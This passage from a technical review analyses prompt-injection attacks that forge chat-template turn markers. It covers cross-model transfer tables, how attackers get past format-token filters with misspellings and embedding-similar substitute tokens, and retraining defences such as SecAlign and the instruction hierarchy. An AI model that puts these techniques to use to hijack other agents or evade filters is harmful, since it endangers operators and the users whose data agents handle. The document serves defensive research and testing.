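The plain attack in this comparison is weak, which makes the template look better. Deng and colleagues tried the same attention-grabbing sentence on eight other models in AgentDojo, and it worked 4.38% of the time. A plain message that claimed to come from the user worked 39.86% of the time. So the rise from 5.18% to 32.05% measures what a template adds to one poorly worded attack, and the template's advantage over the best plain text is probably smaller.

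The method itself works on many models. Zhan and colleagues got forged turns to work on four model families with unrelated tokenizers, and Yang and colleagues on five. Edelman and colleagues found that forged user turns also worked on recent hosted models, including Claude Opus 5, and prefills have worked on models from many developers. One reason is that the necessary conditions are common. Yang and colleagues audited 256 chat tokenizers and found that every one turned at least one typed marker into a reserved id by default.

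### One model's markers on another model

*ChatInject* also wrapped the attack in each model's template and sent it to all the others. The table gives percentage attack success rates on InjecAgent, with results for each model's own template in bold. Gemma-3's template was used, but the model wasn't a target. A dash marks a missing result.

| Target | Plain text | Qwen-3 | gpt-oss | Llama-4 | GLM-4.5 | Kimi-K2 | Grok-2 | Gemma-3 |
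|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 8.6 | **39.4** | 3.0 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 35.8 | 3.1 | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss | 0.2 | 0.1 | **14.1** | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Llama-4 | 50.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 | **79.3** | 14.0 | 31.7 | 17.1 | 40.5 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | **57.2** | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 15.6 | 53.7 | 13.9 | 40.4 | 9.7 | **67.3** | 14.7 | 24.2 |
| Grok-2 | 16.4 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 6.1 | **16.6** | – |

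The averages for matching templates and for plain text are

$$\frac{39.4+14.1+79.3+57.2+67.3+16.6}{6}\approx 45.7\qquad\frac{8.6+0.2+50.1+0.0+15.6+16.4}{6}\approx 15.2$$

The other 35 combinations, which pair a model with a different model's template, average 11.4%. On this benchmark, an attacker who picked another model's markers at random would usually do worse than one who used no markers.

Only three of those 35 combinations beat plain text by more than 10 points. On Kimi-K2, Qwen-3's template raised the success rate from 15.6% to 53.7%, and Llama-4's raised it to 40.4%. On Qwen-3, Kimi-K2's template raised the rate from 8.6% to 35.8%. Kimi-K2's own template was clearly more effective on it than Qwen-3's, with a 95% confidence interval of 64.4% to 70.1%, compared with 50.7% to 56.7%. On Qwen-3, the intervals for its own template and Kimi-K2's overlap.

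GLM-4.5, by contrast, followed the injected instruction in 57.2% of cases when the attack used its own markers and in at most 0.3% when it used another model's. Gpt-oss showed the same pattern at lower rates.

On Llama-4, every foreign template succeeded less often than plain text. This model was already the easiest to attack, and foreign markers cut the success rate from 50.1% to between 14.0% and 40.5%. Nobody has tested why. Unfamiliar markers might make an instruction look like a pasted chat log, or they might break up a sentence that was already effective. Zhan and colleagues found a similar drop on Llama-3.1, where the model's own markers, split into subwords, did worse than plain labels.

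On the five models other than Qwen-3, Qwen-3's template averages 17.8%, compared with 16.5% for plain text, and all of the advantage comes from Kimi-K2. *ChatInject* concludes that the template transfers strongly, but the 21.4% average it cites includes Qwen-3 itself.

Foreign templates did better on AgentDojo. They beat plain text in 25 of 34 combinations and succeeded 8.9% of the time on average, compared with 5.2% for plain text and 32.4% for matching templates. More than half of that 8.9% comes from Qwen-3 as the target, which followed the injected instruction in 47.0% of cases with Kimi-K2's markers and 36.0% with gpt-oss's. On the other five models, foreign templates averaged 4.9% and plain text 2.7%. Foreign templates are therefore a real danger for an agent built on Qwen-3, while on GLM-4.5 the best of them reached 3.3%.

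### What the successful pairs have in common

The obvious explanation for Qwen-3 and Kimi-K2 is that they use the same markers. Their templates show that this is only partly true.

| Model | How a turn opens | How a turn ends |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | one start marker for all roles, then the role name | ChatML's end marker |
| Kimi-K2 | a different marker for each role, the role name, then a dividing marker | ChatML's end marker |
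| gpt-oss | a start marker, the role name, then a message marker | its own end marker |
| Llama-4 | the role name between two header markers | its own end marker |
| GLM-4.5 | a different marker for each role | no separate marker in the forged turns |
| Grok-2 | a plain label such as "System:" | a separator |

Qwen-3 and Kimi-K2 share the marker that ends a turn but not the one that starts it. The shared marker may be enough to make the tool result appear to finish early, though the model must then infer from unfamiliar markers that a new turn has begun. *ChatInject* doesn't test this, which would require changing only the end marker and seeing whether the transfer disappears. A shared marker can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-4's template worked well on Kimi-K2 and the two have no markers in common. In the other direction, Kimi-K2's template lowered the success rate on Llama-4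 by 18.4 points.

#### Measured similarity

*ChatInject* did test a broader idea, that a template transfers better if the target model represents it as similar to its own. The researchers joined all of a template's role tags into one string and ran it through a smaller model from the target's family. They averaged the vectors in the last layer, which gives a single vector $E(T)$ for template $T$, and compared two templates by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

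$$\text{similarity}(T,T')=\frac{E(T)\cdot E(T')}{\lVert E(T)\rVert\,\lVert E(T')\rVert}$$

The comparison covered three target models, Qwen-3, gpt-oss and Llama-4. On AgentDojo, foreign templates more similar to the target's own tended to succeed more often. The table lists the foreign templates tested on Qwen-3 from most to least similar, with attack success rates in per cent.

| Template | AgentDojo | InjecAgent |
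|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 47.0 | 35.8 |
| gpt-oss | 36.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-4 | 27.3 | 4.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 15.4 | 3.2 |
| Grok-2 | 19.2 | 3.1 |

The AgentDojo results follow the similarity ranking almost exactly. On InjecAgent, only Kimi-K2's template worked. The other four were about equally ineffective, so using a somewhat similar template did not help the attacker.

Templates rewritten in Unicode lookalike characters also fit the idea. They were less similar to the originals than any foreign template was, and on all three targets they succeeded about as often as plain text. But the evidence is a correlation across a handful of templates. Two templates can have similar vectors because they share a marker, a layout or a set of role names, and the similarity measure doesn't show which of these matters.

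#### Tokenizers and training data

Another explanation is that a foreign marker normally has no reserved id in the target's tokenizer, so it arrives as subwords. A model that relies heavily on reserved ids should then ignore it. GLM-4.5 fits this explanation well, because forged turns mostly failed on it when Zhan and colleagues split its own markers into subwords. Qwen3-8B responded mostly to the text of a marker, and it belongs to the family that was most open to foreign templates on AgentDojo. This explanation is an inference from two separate studies. *ChatInject* reached its models through a hosted service, so outsiders can't see which ids the models received.

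The general method works across unrelated tokenizers, so it doesn't require similar ones. But none of these studies shows whether similar tokenizers help one model's markers work on another.

Models may also have learned other models' markers in training. ChatML appears widely in online documentation and code, and developers sometimes train on conversations that other models produced. Against gpt-oss-120b, Qwen-3's ChatML markers had the highest success rate of any foreign template in AgentDojo, at 10.8%, but only a 0.1% success rate in InjecAgent. No experiment has compared models trained with and without foreign markers, so the role of training data is still a guess.

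Text may also work simply because it looks like a message boundary. Yang and colleagues misspelled each model's own markers so that they could not become reserved token ids. With the misspelled markers, the attack succeeded 93.0% of the time, compared with 62.5% without any markers. But the task was easy, and the misspelled markers still resembled the real ones. The InjecAgent table suggests that on harder tasks, boundary-like text in another model's style often isn't enough.

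### Models whose templates are unknown

The companies behind GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini-2.5-Pro haven't published those models' templates, but all three have released related open-weight models. *ChatInject* tried seven open templates on each of the three closed models. The table shows the success rates, again in per cent, for plain text, the template of the related open model, and the best of the other six templates.

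| Target and benchmark | Plain text | Open relative's template | Best other template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 9.6 | 23.6 (gpt-oss) | 31.7 (Qwen-3) |
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 6.4 | 40.1 (gpt-oss) | 31.4 (Kimi-K2) |
| Grok-3, InjecAgent | 2.3 | 19.7 (Grok-2) | 50.9 (Gemma-3) |
| Grok-3, AgentDojo | 8.2 | 37.0 (Grok-2) | 33.2 (Qwen-3) |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, InjecAgent | 1.4 | 20.2 (Gemma-3) | 27.4 (Qwen-3) |
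| Gemini-2.5-Pro, AgentDojo | 8.2 | 10.3 (Gemma-3) | 10.1 (Qwen-3) |

The last column overstates what an attacker could expect, because an attacker wouldn't know in advance which template was best. Averaged over all seven templates and all three models, the rate was 15.7% on InjecAgent, compared with 4.4% for plain text, and 15.8% on AgentDojo, compared with 7.6%. These closed models were therefore more vulnerable to borrowed templates than most of the open models. Gemini-2.5-Pro was an exception on AgentDojo, where five of the seven templates did worse than plain text and the other two were not clearly better.

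*ChatInject* takes the results as a sign that closed models use templates much like those of their open relatives, and proposes using successful transfer to judge how similar two templates are. The InjecAgent results don't support this. The open relative's template wasn't the most effective one against any of the three models, and Grok-3 followed far more instructions in Google's Gemma-3 format than in its own predecessor's. Unless xAI adopted Google's markers, something other than similar templates must have helped the attack transfer.

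#### Mixing templates

An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent runs on can also combine several templates in one forgery. *ChatInject* tested this on Qwen-3, gpt-oss and Llama-4 in AgentDojo. The mixtures worked better than plain text on all three models, and varied less in their results than a single template picked at random. But every mixture included the target's real template, so the results apply to an attacker who doesn't know which of several published templates is in use. They don't show how well a mixture would work against a template that nobody outside the company has seen.

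#### Generating templates

Deng and colleagues used software to generate thousands of variations on 78 public templates and search for ones that worked on a particular target. On AgentDojo, the templates it found succeeded 79.76% of the time on average, compared with 54.09% for ready-made templates from open models, most of them related to the targets. Their version of the *ChatInject* attack succeeded 38.46% of the time, slightly less than the best plain-language attack at 39.86%. They describe 79.76% as the average for seven closed models, but that average also includes the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2. Without that model, the average is 78.0%.

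The generated templates succeeded at least 78% of the time on every model except Gemini-2.5-Flash, where they succeeded 38.77% of the time and the best plain-language attack succeeded 36.52% of the time. Deng and colleagues think this model was too poor at following instructions to carry out complicated injected tasks, and they argue that more capable models are more vulnerable. Two comparisons are consistent with this: the success rate was 90.69% on the newer Gemini-3-Flash, and it was higher on GPT-4.1 (90.46%) than on GPT-4o (81.96%). However, Qwen3-Max was no more vulnerable than the lighter Qwen-Flash.

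Much of the 79.76% isn't transfer in the strict sense, because the software used the target's own responses to choose templates. On one group of office tasks, this search used about 184 million tokens. The result shows that keeping a template secret gives little protection against someone who can query the model many times. The plain-language attack and the ready-made templates weren't tuned to the target, so the 54.09% for ready-made templates is better evidence of how well markers carry over, although it includes DeepSeek-V3.2 attacked with its own template.

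Deng and colleagues also tested 942 commercial agents inside a large technology company and found 70 vulnerabilities, which the vendors confirmed. They don't report how many attempts this took, so the success rate is unknown, but the findings show that the attacks work outside benchmarks.

#### Jailbreaks without markers

For jailbreaks, the closest comparison is *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), which used simulated conversations instead of format tokens. It developed attacks against a single open model and sent them unchanged to closed models not used in the search. On three models from OpenAI and Google, an average of 76.7% of the attacks produced harmful content, and 22.5% produced content with the highest harm score. Among open models, attacks developed on stronger models often worked on smaller ones, but the largest model resisted many attacks developed elsewhere. Fake conversations can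 evidently carry over between models without format tokens, but these results don't show how much the tokens would add.

### What this means for testing a model

The evidence is strong that forging a model's own turns works across families, developers and tokenizers. Whether another model's markers work depends on the pair of models, and so far the only way to find out is to try them. On InjecAgent, GPT-4o followed the injected instruction in 0.7% of cases with Grok-2's markers and in 31.7% with Qwen-3's, so a developer who tests an agent with only one borrowed template could badly misjudge its vulnerability.

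## Why filtering format tokens does not close the gap

The operator of a chat service or an agent handles all text before the model reads it, and can delete forged markers, reject any input that contains one, or encode them as ordinary subwords. Each method stops an attacker who types a published marker exactly as the developer wrote it. But an attacker can get past all three by typing something else that the model reacts to in the same way.

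### Deleting, rejecting and re-encoding

A deletion filter strips known markers from each untrusted string before the template adds the real ones. This removes the characters as well as the reserved id, which should help on Qwen3-8B, where the characters account for most of a forged turn's effect. But it also damages legitimate text. If a programmer pastes in a chat template and asks why it fails, the filter silently removes the strings the question is about. Zhan and colleagues point out that nobody can reverse the deletion, because a marker and an empty string produce the same output.

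The filter has to run repeatedly until it finds no more markers, because removing one can join the text on either side into another. It also has to run after any step that rewrites the text, such as decoding the character codes in a web page.

A filter can reject text instead of altering it, as OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, does by default. According to a copy of its source code on GeneNetwork, special tokens can trick a model into unwanted behaviour, so the library raises an error when text matches one, unless the developer tells it to encode that text normally. The text splitter in LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, keeps the same default. A program that indexes a company's documents may therefore stop at a harmless page about chat templates. Rejection also lets outsiders interfere with agents, because anyone who can write on a page that an agent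 reads may make the task fail by typing a special token there.

Re-encoding does the least damage. The model still receives every character, and a quoted marker takes a few extra tokens. Zhan and colleagues built such an encoder and ran it with three models' tokenizers on 545 harmless tool results from AgentDojo and 17 from InjecAgent, and it changed no tokens. They also gave an agent 57 harmless AgentDojo tasks, and it completed 69.0% with the encoder and 64.9% without it. That difference is almost certainly noise, because the tasks came from the same three suites as the AgentDojo tool results, where the encoder had changed nothing. For the same reason, the test doesn't measure how re-encoding affects work on text that quotes markers. Re-encoding might help there, since a quoted marker would otherwise reach the model as a real turn boundary.

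Filters can do little about templates that label each speaker in plain text, as Vicuna's and Grok-2's do with labels such as "System:". Deleting or rejecting these labels would also damage or block pasted transcripts that contain them. Re-encoding the labels as ordinary text would change nothing because they have no reserved token ids.

### Two encodings in one prompt

The standard tool for re-encoding is `split_special_tokens`, the tokenizer setting that Willison tried on Phi-3. It dates from August 2023. It is off by default in version 5.8.1 of Hugging Face's library, according to the company's *Utilities for Tokenizers*.

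An operator can't simply turn it on for a whole prompt, because the tokenizer would split the real markers too. Let $\tau$ be normal tokenization, which recognises markers, and $\tau_0$ the version that splits them. If $a$ is everything before the untrusted text $u$, and $c$ everything after it, the operator can produce any of these:

$$\tau(a\oplus u\oplus c)\qquad \tau_0(a\oplus u\oplus c)\qquad \tau(a)\oplus\tau_0(u)\oplus\tau(c)$$

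The first gives reserved ids to both real and forged markers, the second to neither, and the third only to the real ones. To produce the third, the operator's software needs the start and end positions of $u$ when it tokenizes the prompt.

Much software writes the whole conversation out as one string before tokenizing it, and the string doesn't record who wrote which part, so that information is often already lost. Hugging Face's function for applying chat templates doesn't handle this correctly for many models, though in 2024 Willison thought it should and wanted to see confirmation. Zhan and colleagues put markers inside messages, applied the template, and found the markers' reserved ids in the finished prompt.

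#### Defaults in serving software

vLLM, which let typed markers through as reserved ids in version 0.11.0, also had a bug that shows how this confusion can cause trouble of a different kind. OSV's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), a security advisory, reports that versions from 0.6.1 up to 0.20.0 treated text that spelled out special tokens as control input. If somebody typed the marker for an image without sending one, the software looked for image data that didn't exist and crashed, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026). Version 0.20.0 isn't affected, but fixing this crash doesn't by itself stop typed chat markers from becoming reserved ids.

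A library's safe default doesn't protect against typed markers if other software bypasses it. The serving library *dynamo-llm 1.1.1*, whose source code is on Docs.rs, wraps a version of tiktoken and calls a function that recognises special tokens in its input, so typed markers don't trigger the usual error.

llama.cpp, a program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware, can keep track of where text came from. Its template engine labels the pieces that came from user input, keeps the labels while it assembles the prompt, and produces a list of labelled pieces instead of one string. The server can then decide how to tokenize each piece. Developers have to switch this on, and the documentation warns of two side effects. Some templates build a marker from the role name supplied with a message, and part of that marker now counts as user input, so it stops working. Others put a space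 before each message so that it merges with the first word, but the space now becomes a token of its own. Stray spaces aren't always harmless, as Lin and colleagues found with Vicuna.

The labelling rules also have a weak point, because user text would lose its label if a template used its "join" operation to combine it with template text. The joined result counts as user input only if every piece did.

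Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* describes a simpler design. The company's first tokenizer encoded instruction tags as ordinary text, so users could type them. Its later tokenizers all insert control-token ids directly and encode the messages separately, like the third expression above, so typing a tag's characters never produces its id. This protection comes from the tokenizing procedure, so other software that first writes the conversation out as a string could lose it.

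Developers who write their own encoder can break it without noticing. Calling the tokenizer's lowest layer directly avoids the search for markers, but Zhan and colleagues warn against it because it also skips earlier processing steps. The encoder then drops leading spaces, loses some accents and deletes emoji. A typical test misses these errors because it uses only plain characters.

### Structural tokens that nobody declared special

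`split_special_tokens` affects only the tokens that a model's configuration declares special. When developers add a token to a tokenizer, the token gets its own id and the tokenizer stops splitting it. Developers choose separately whether to declare the token special. According to Hugging Face, declaring it special mostly changes how the tokenizer normalises text, and also lets software omit the token when converting the model's output back into text.

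A token can be structural for the model without being special for the tokenizer. When Qwen3 calls a tool, it writes the call between a pair of markers, which the agent's software uses to find the call in the output. If the developers declared these markers special, a common decoding option would remove them and the software might miss the call. That is probably why many developers leave such markers undeclared. The model receives only the token's id and vector, not the declaration, and it has learned from training what usually follows them.

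On Qwen3-8B, the undeclared tokens include the markers around tool calls, tool results and reasoning. With the setting on, the tokenizer splits a forged start-of-turn marker into subwords but still turns a forged end-of-tool-result marker into a single reserved id, without raising an error.

#### A census of 400 models

To find out how common this is, Zhan and colleagues tested the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on the Hugging Face Hub that had a chat template and a tokenizer that loaded without custom code. For each model, they encoded every added token with the setting on and off. If a token produced the same single id both times, the setting had missed it. They counted a token only if an attacker could place its id in a prompt by typing its characters in a message. They grouped models whose tokenizers behaved identically.

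This left 67 distinct configurations. In 33 of them, which cover 255 of the 400 models, the setting missed at least one token used for tools or reasoning. The median number missed in those 33 was 4, and the maximum was 19. In four models, the setting also missed an ordinary role marker. The table lists some well-known families.

| Models | Tool and reasoning tokens that the setting misses |
|---|---|
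| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 |
| GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 | 10 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7 |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | 6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 6 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 5 |
| Llama-3.1 and Llama-3.3 | 0 |
| gpt-oss | 0 |

Zhan and colleagues describe the missed tokens as the ones that carry tool output, but their category also includes the markers for tool calls and for reasoning. A configuration that missed only a reasoning marker would still be among the 33, so the number that miss a tool-result marker may be lower.

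A custom encoder can handle undeclared tokens by ignoring all added tokens in untrusted text. Kimi-K2 needs one more step because five of its tool tokens are part of the ordinary vocabulary. The encoder must forbid those five ids and encode the same characters with the shortest alternative token sequence. Such a sequence always exists because the vocabulary has a token for every byte.

#### What the missed tokens are worth

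The researchers also tested how much an attacker gains from the missed tokens. They used only undeclared tokens to forge the end of a tool result and the start of a second one, then compared reserved ids with subwords, as they had for forged system turns. The reserved ids raised attack success by 9.4 to 19.9 percentage points on the four models tested, so attackers can still exploit the tokens that the setting misses.

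However, a fake tool result was a much weaker attack than a forged system turn. When both used reserved ids, its success rate was 18 points lower on Qwen3-32B, 25 on Qwen3-8B, 45 on Seed-OSS and 51 on GLM-4.5. Declaring every tool marker special would close the hole, but an attacker can do more by finding substitutes for the markers that the setting already covers.

### An attacker who tries other spellings

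Zhan and colleagues tested re-encoding against attackers who knew that reserved markers would reach the model as subwords and who could write any other text instead. One attacker had only six alternative spellings, which the researchers fixed in advance. The other tried 115 to 133 alternatives per model on one set of cases, and the researchers measured the best of these on a separate set. The table shows the percentage of direct-harm attacks that succeeded.

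| Model | No defence | Re-encoding, six fixed spellings | Re-encoding, after a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0 | 52.8 | 92.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0 | 26.3 | 70.4 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8 | 33.0 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7 | 74.9 | 81.2 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, re-encoding limited attacks using the six fixed spellings to a 52.8% success rate, about the same as plain labels such as "System:". The search then recovered 39.4 of the 45.2 percentage points that the defence had removed, or 87%. It recovered 96% on GLM-4.5 and 76% on Seed-OSS. Re-encoding did little on Qwen3-8B, where data-stealing attacks found by the search succeeded 93.1% of the time with or without the defence.

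On Llama, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS, the most successful alternative replaced each marker with an ordinary token that has a similar embedding, so the resulting text needn't look like a chat template. Alternatives that resembled Llama's markers succeeded only 50% to 59% of the time during the search. On Qwen3-8B, which responds strongly to a marker's text, the most successful alternative was a slight misspelling of the marker. Filters that delete exact markers or reject text containing them would also miss all of these alternatives.

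Researchers who attacked hosted chat services in 2025 also found that sanitising input was not enough, because they could replace the special tokens that a service removed with ordinary tokens that had similar embeddings.

Searching for an alternative takes more effort than copying a marker from a model's documentation. Testing 115 alternatives on 110 direct-harm cases took more than 12,000 runs per model, and comparing embeddings requires the model's weights. Neither requirement is much of an obstacle with an open-weight model. Attackers can download a copy, search in private and send only the finished text to somebody else's agent, so the operator never sees the failed attempts.

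The test used single tool calls on InjecAgent. Zhan and colleagues didn't run the searched spellings on AgentDojo, where the spellings could succeed much less often because longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail or ignore the instruction.

#### How an ordinary token can replace a marker

A filter works with characters or ids, but the model computes with vectors. Suppose, as a simplification, that an early layer detects turn boundaries by measuring how far each token's embedding $v$ points in some direction $w$:

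$$\text{signal}(v)=w\cdot v$$

Chat training gives the reserved marker a strong signal, but it does not force that signal to zero for the other tokens in a vocabulary of more than 100,000. An ordinary token can therefore produce a fairly strong signal by accident, even if most of its embedding represents something unrelated.

On this account, the overall similarity between two embeddings is only a rough guide to how well one token can substitute for the other, because substitution depends on how far they agree along $w$. The results fit this account, since the ordinary token closest to the marker was not the most effective substitute on any of the three models. But the experiments didn't identify such a direction.

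Each known substitute that an operator adds to the filter damages more of the harmless input, because ordinary text uses those tokens too. There is also no list of the other tokens that would work. Some attacks, such as imitating the style of the model's own reasoning, don't need a substitute for a marker.

### Why operators should still filter

Without a filter, an attacker needs only a marker that the developer has published. Re-encoding the marker stops many of these attacks without retraining. In AgentDojo's travel tasks, Zhan and colleagues found that re-encoding cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-32B from 17.3% to 1.6%, with the text and number of tokens unchanged. Few attackers may bother to search for a substitute if the real marker works on most other agents.

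Filtering also guarantees that every reserved id in a prompt came from the operator's own software. Without it, training a model to trust reserved markers more than text that resembles them wouldn't help much, because an attacker could type the real markers.

For agents, re-encoding is usually the best choice because it preserves the text and doesn't let a stranger stop a task. Rejection suits interfaces where markers have no legitimate use, such as a form for a customer's name and address. An operator who controls the tokenizer has little reason to delete markers, but a developer who can only send strings to someone else's service can't re-encode them.

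### When the attacker runs the model

These filters protect an operator from text that other people write. For example, a company that runs an email agent on Qwen3 wants the agent to ignore forged turns, and it can filter format tokens because it controls the tokenizer.

A person who downloads Qwen3 to get harmful answers runs the model themselves, so they can leave the filter off. Even with the filter on, they could remove the chat template or prefill the reply, and the filter would have no forged format tokens to catch.

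Model developers can still make filtering easier for operators who want it. The 400 models in the census share 67 tokenizer configurations, and GLM-4.6 uses the same one as GLM-4.5, so corrections to a few widely copied files could reach many users. Anyone who preferred the old behaviour could change the file back.

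## Retraining models to keep roles apart

Filtering doesn't change the model, so an attack still works if the filter misses text that the model mistakes for a turn boundary. Developers can also retrain the model, either to refuse particular attacks or to treat text differently depending on who supplied it.

### Training on the attacks

Jiang and colleagues tried the direct remedy in 2024 by training Vicuna to give a fixed refusal to requests sent with an altered template or a prefill. To check whether this made the model's ordinary replies worse, they used MT-Bench, a set of conversations that a judge scores out of 10. Three further runs mixed in ordinary instructions. The table shows the MT-Bench scores and the percentage of AdvBench requests outside the training set that got a reply Llama-Guard-2 classified as harmful.

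| Training | Markers removed | ChatML | Fixed opening | Tailored opening | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40.4 | 37.9 | 89.4 | 88.5 | 6.28 |
| attacks only, 5 passes | 2.6 | 33.3 | 23.1 | 30.8 | 6.15 |
| attacks only, 20 passes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 6.4 | 6.02 |
| "20%" mixture, 5 passes | 0.0 | 79.5 | 68.0 | 73.7 | 5.37 |
| "80%" mixture, 5 passes | 0.0 | 33.3 | 17.3 | 19.2 | 6.36 |
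| "80%" mixture, 20 passes | 0.6 | 23.0 | 50.6 | 66.0 | 5.26 |

The paper contradicts itself on whether 20% and 80% are the shares of ordinary or of adversarial examples.

Jiang and colleagues call the fall from 6.28 to 6.02 significant. By their comparison, it took Vicuna from about the level of Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model to below that of the 7-billion one. But the other runs don't suggest that making a model safer always lowers its score by a fixed amount. One retrained model scored higher than the original and still resisted most prefills. Training four times as long on the same mixture made the model less useful and much easier to attack with a prefill. Because results varied so much between settings, the 0.26-point loss is a rough figure.

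Later training seems to reduce models' usefulness less. The deeper refusal training that Qi and colleagues designed against prefills lowered Llama 2's helpfulness only slightly, and the best recent defences against prompt injection reportedly cause almost no loss. But these studies used other models, attacks and measures, so they don't show how much usefulness a model would lose today if it were trained to resist the attacks in the table.

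### Ranking instructions by speaker

Another approach is to teach the model a general rule about authority. In 2024, Wallace and others at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, in which system messages outrank user messages and user messages outrank tool results. The model is trained on examples with instructions at different ranks. It learns to follow a lower-ranked instruction that is compatible with the higher-ranked one, and to reply as though the lower-ranked instruction weren't there if the two conflict. For example, if the system message limits the model to cooking questions, a user who asks for a recipe in French should get one, but a user who tells the model to forget the limit and give legal advice should not get that advice.

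*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested how well recent commercial models resist instructions in tool results, the role these models are meant to trust least. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time on GPT-5 and 2.3% on Gemini 3 Pro. On SEP, a set of about 9,100 everyday tasks that each contain a different stray instruction, attacks using six phrasings each succeeded 52.6% of the time on GPT-5 and 74.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

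A model that consistently treated tool text as data would do well on both tests. These models seem to have learned to avoid harmful tool calls but not to ignore harmless instructions in tool text. That may be a sensible priority, since following a stray instruction on SEP does little damage. The results can't be credited to the hierarchy alone, because hosted services may have other defences around the model.

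### Ignoring instructions inside data

An agent that summarises web pages rarely needs to follow instructions written on them, so a developer can use a simpler rule and train it never to follow instructions in the data. StruQ, a method from 2024, gives untrusted text its own message type and fine-tunes the model on examples with simulated injections, where the target output is always the response to the trusted instruction.

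*SecAlign* (2024) kept the separate message type and also trained the model on which answer to avoid. In one of the examples in *Meta-SecAlign*, the user asks for a recipe for a named dish. The data field contains the word "Omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The preferred reply $y_w$ is an omelette recipe, and the rejected reply $y_l$ is a history of yoga. If $x$ is the whole input, the model's preference for the good reply is

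$$g_\theta(x)=\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log p_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

and the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(x)-g_{\text{ref}}(x)\,]\big)$$

Here $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the same preference in a frozen copy of the model from before training, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model's preference for the recipe over the history of yoga increases relative to the frozen copy's. This objective is called direct preference optimisation (DPO) and is also common in ordinary chat training.

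SecAlign's developers reported good security with little loss of ability. But when Chen and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.3-70B, it severely reduced the model's ability to do agent tasks. The table compares SecAlign with their improved version, Meta-SecAlign. All figures are percentages, and WASP is a benchmark of web-browsing tasks.

| | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
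| AgentDojo tasks completed | 59.8 | 6.2 | 84.5 |
| WASP tasks completed | 62.2 | 45.9 | 59.5 |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 14.7 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| InjecAgent attacks that succeeded | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| SEP attacks that succeeded | 99.7 | 12.4 | 4.0 |

SecAlign's zero on AgentDojo means very little, because an agent that completes 6.2% of its tasks hardly does anything, including what an attacker wants.

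Chen and colleagues traced much of the problem to the training examples, where the injection always came at the end of the data. The model had learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the user's request comes after a system message containing a list of rules, so the model ignored the request and returned an empty reply.

Meta-SecAlign puts the injection at the start of the data in 45% of training examples and at the end in another 45%. The remaining 10% contain a fake reply followed by a fake new instruction, which is a simple kind of forged turn. Meta-SecAlign also uses training replies written by the undefended model, whereas SecAlign used replies from an old OpenAI model. Both changes were necessary, because with either one alone the model completed only 15.5% of AgentDojo tasks.

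The rise from 59.8% to 84.5% is specific to Llama-3.3-70B, which before the training often failed to produce a usable tool call or got stuck in a loop. Three other models lost between 1.0 and 2.1 points on AgentDojo. The loss of ability on these tests is now small, but SecAlign's history shows that a developer can easily miss a large loss by measuring the wrong tasks.

The method relies on the software to keep untrusted text inside its own message type, so it also needs the tokenizer protections. It assumes an honest user and doesn't address jailbreaks. Anyone with the weights could easily undo the training, because it produces a separate set of weight changes that they could scale down to zero. Chen and colleagues present this scaling as a convenience for operators who want to trade some security for ability.

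### Shortcuts that look like roles

SecAlign learned to rely on the position of text instead of its role. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) suspected that such errors were common and that the usual tests couldn't detect them. In those tests, attacks appear only in the untrusted role, during both training and evaluation, so a model can do well by recognising what attacks look like, without identifying who wrote them.

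They first examined a GPT-3.5 model that they had fine-tuned on data built according to the instruction hierarchy. A system message told the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice, and a user then made such a request. The researchers extended either the user's message or the system message with a sentence telling the model to ignore its constraints. Only the system message is allowed to lift a restriction. The table shows the percentage of requests the model refused.

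| Model | Override in the user's message | Override in the system message |
|---|---|---|
| before fine-tuning | 100 | 74 |
| after fine-tuning | 99.8 | 99.2 |

Fine-tuning reduced the difference between the two speakers from 26 points to 0.6. The model had apparently learned to refuse whenever it read an override, whoever wrote it. The test is imperfect because a system message that sets a rule and then cancels it contradicts itself, so refusing is defensible. The test also used a reconstruction of the training, not OpenAI's own models.

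#### Training without any attacks

For their main experiment, Wang and colleagues left attacks out of the training data, so the model couldn't do well in testing by memorising attacks from it. They wrote about 2,300 examples in which the user's text could be either data or an instruction. In one, the system message asks whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?" The correct reply is "Hypothetical" rather than an answer to the user's question. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on these examples and then tested it as a password checker, using attacks that people had written for online hacking games.

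The model did much better than before on all four sets of attacks, but it made some odd mistakes, such as abandoning the password check when the user asked for a grammar check, a type of task that had appeared in system messages during training. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation examples, the replies hardly changed. The model was following whichever text resembled a system task from training, regardless of the text's role.

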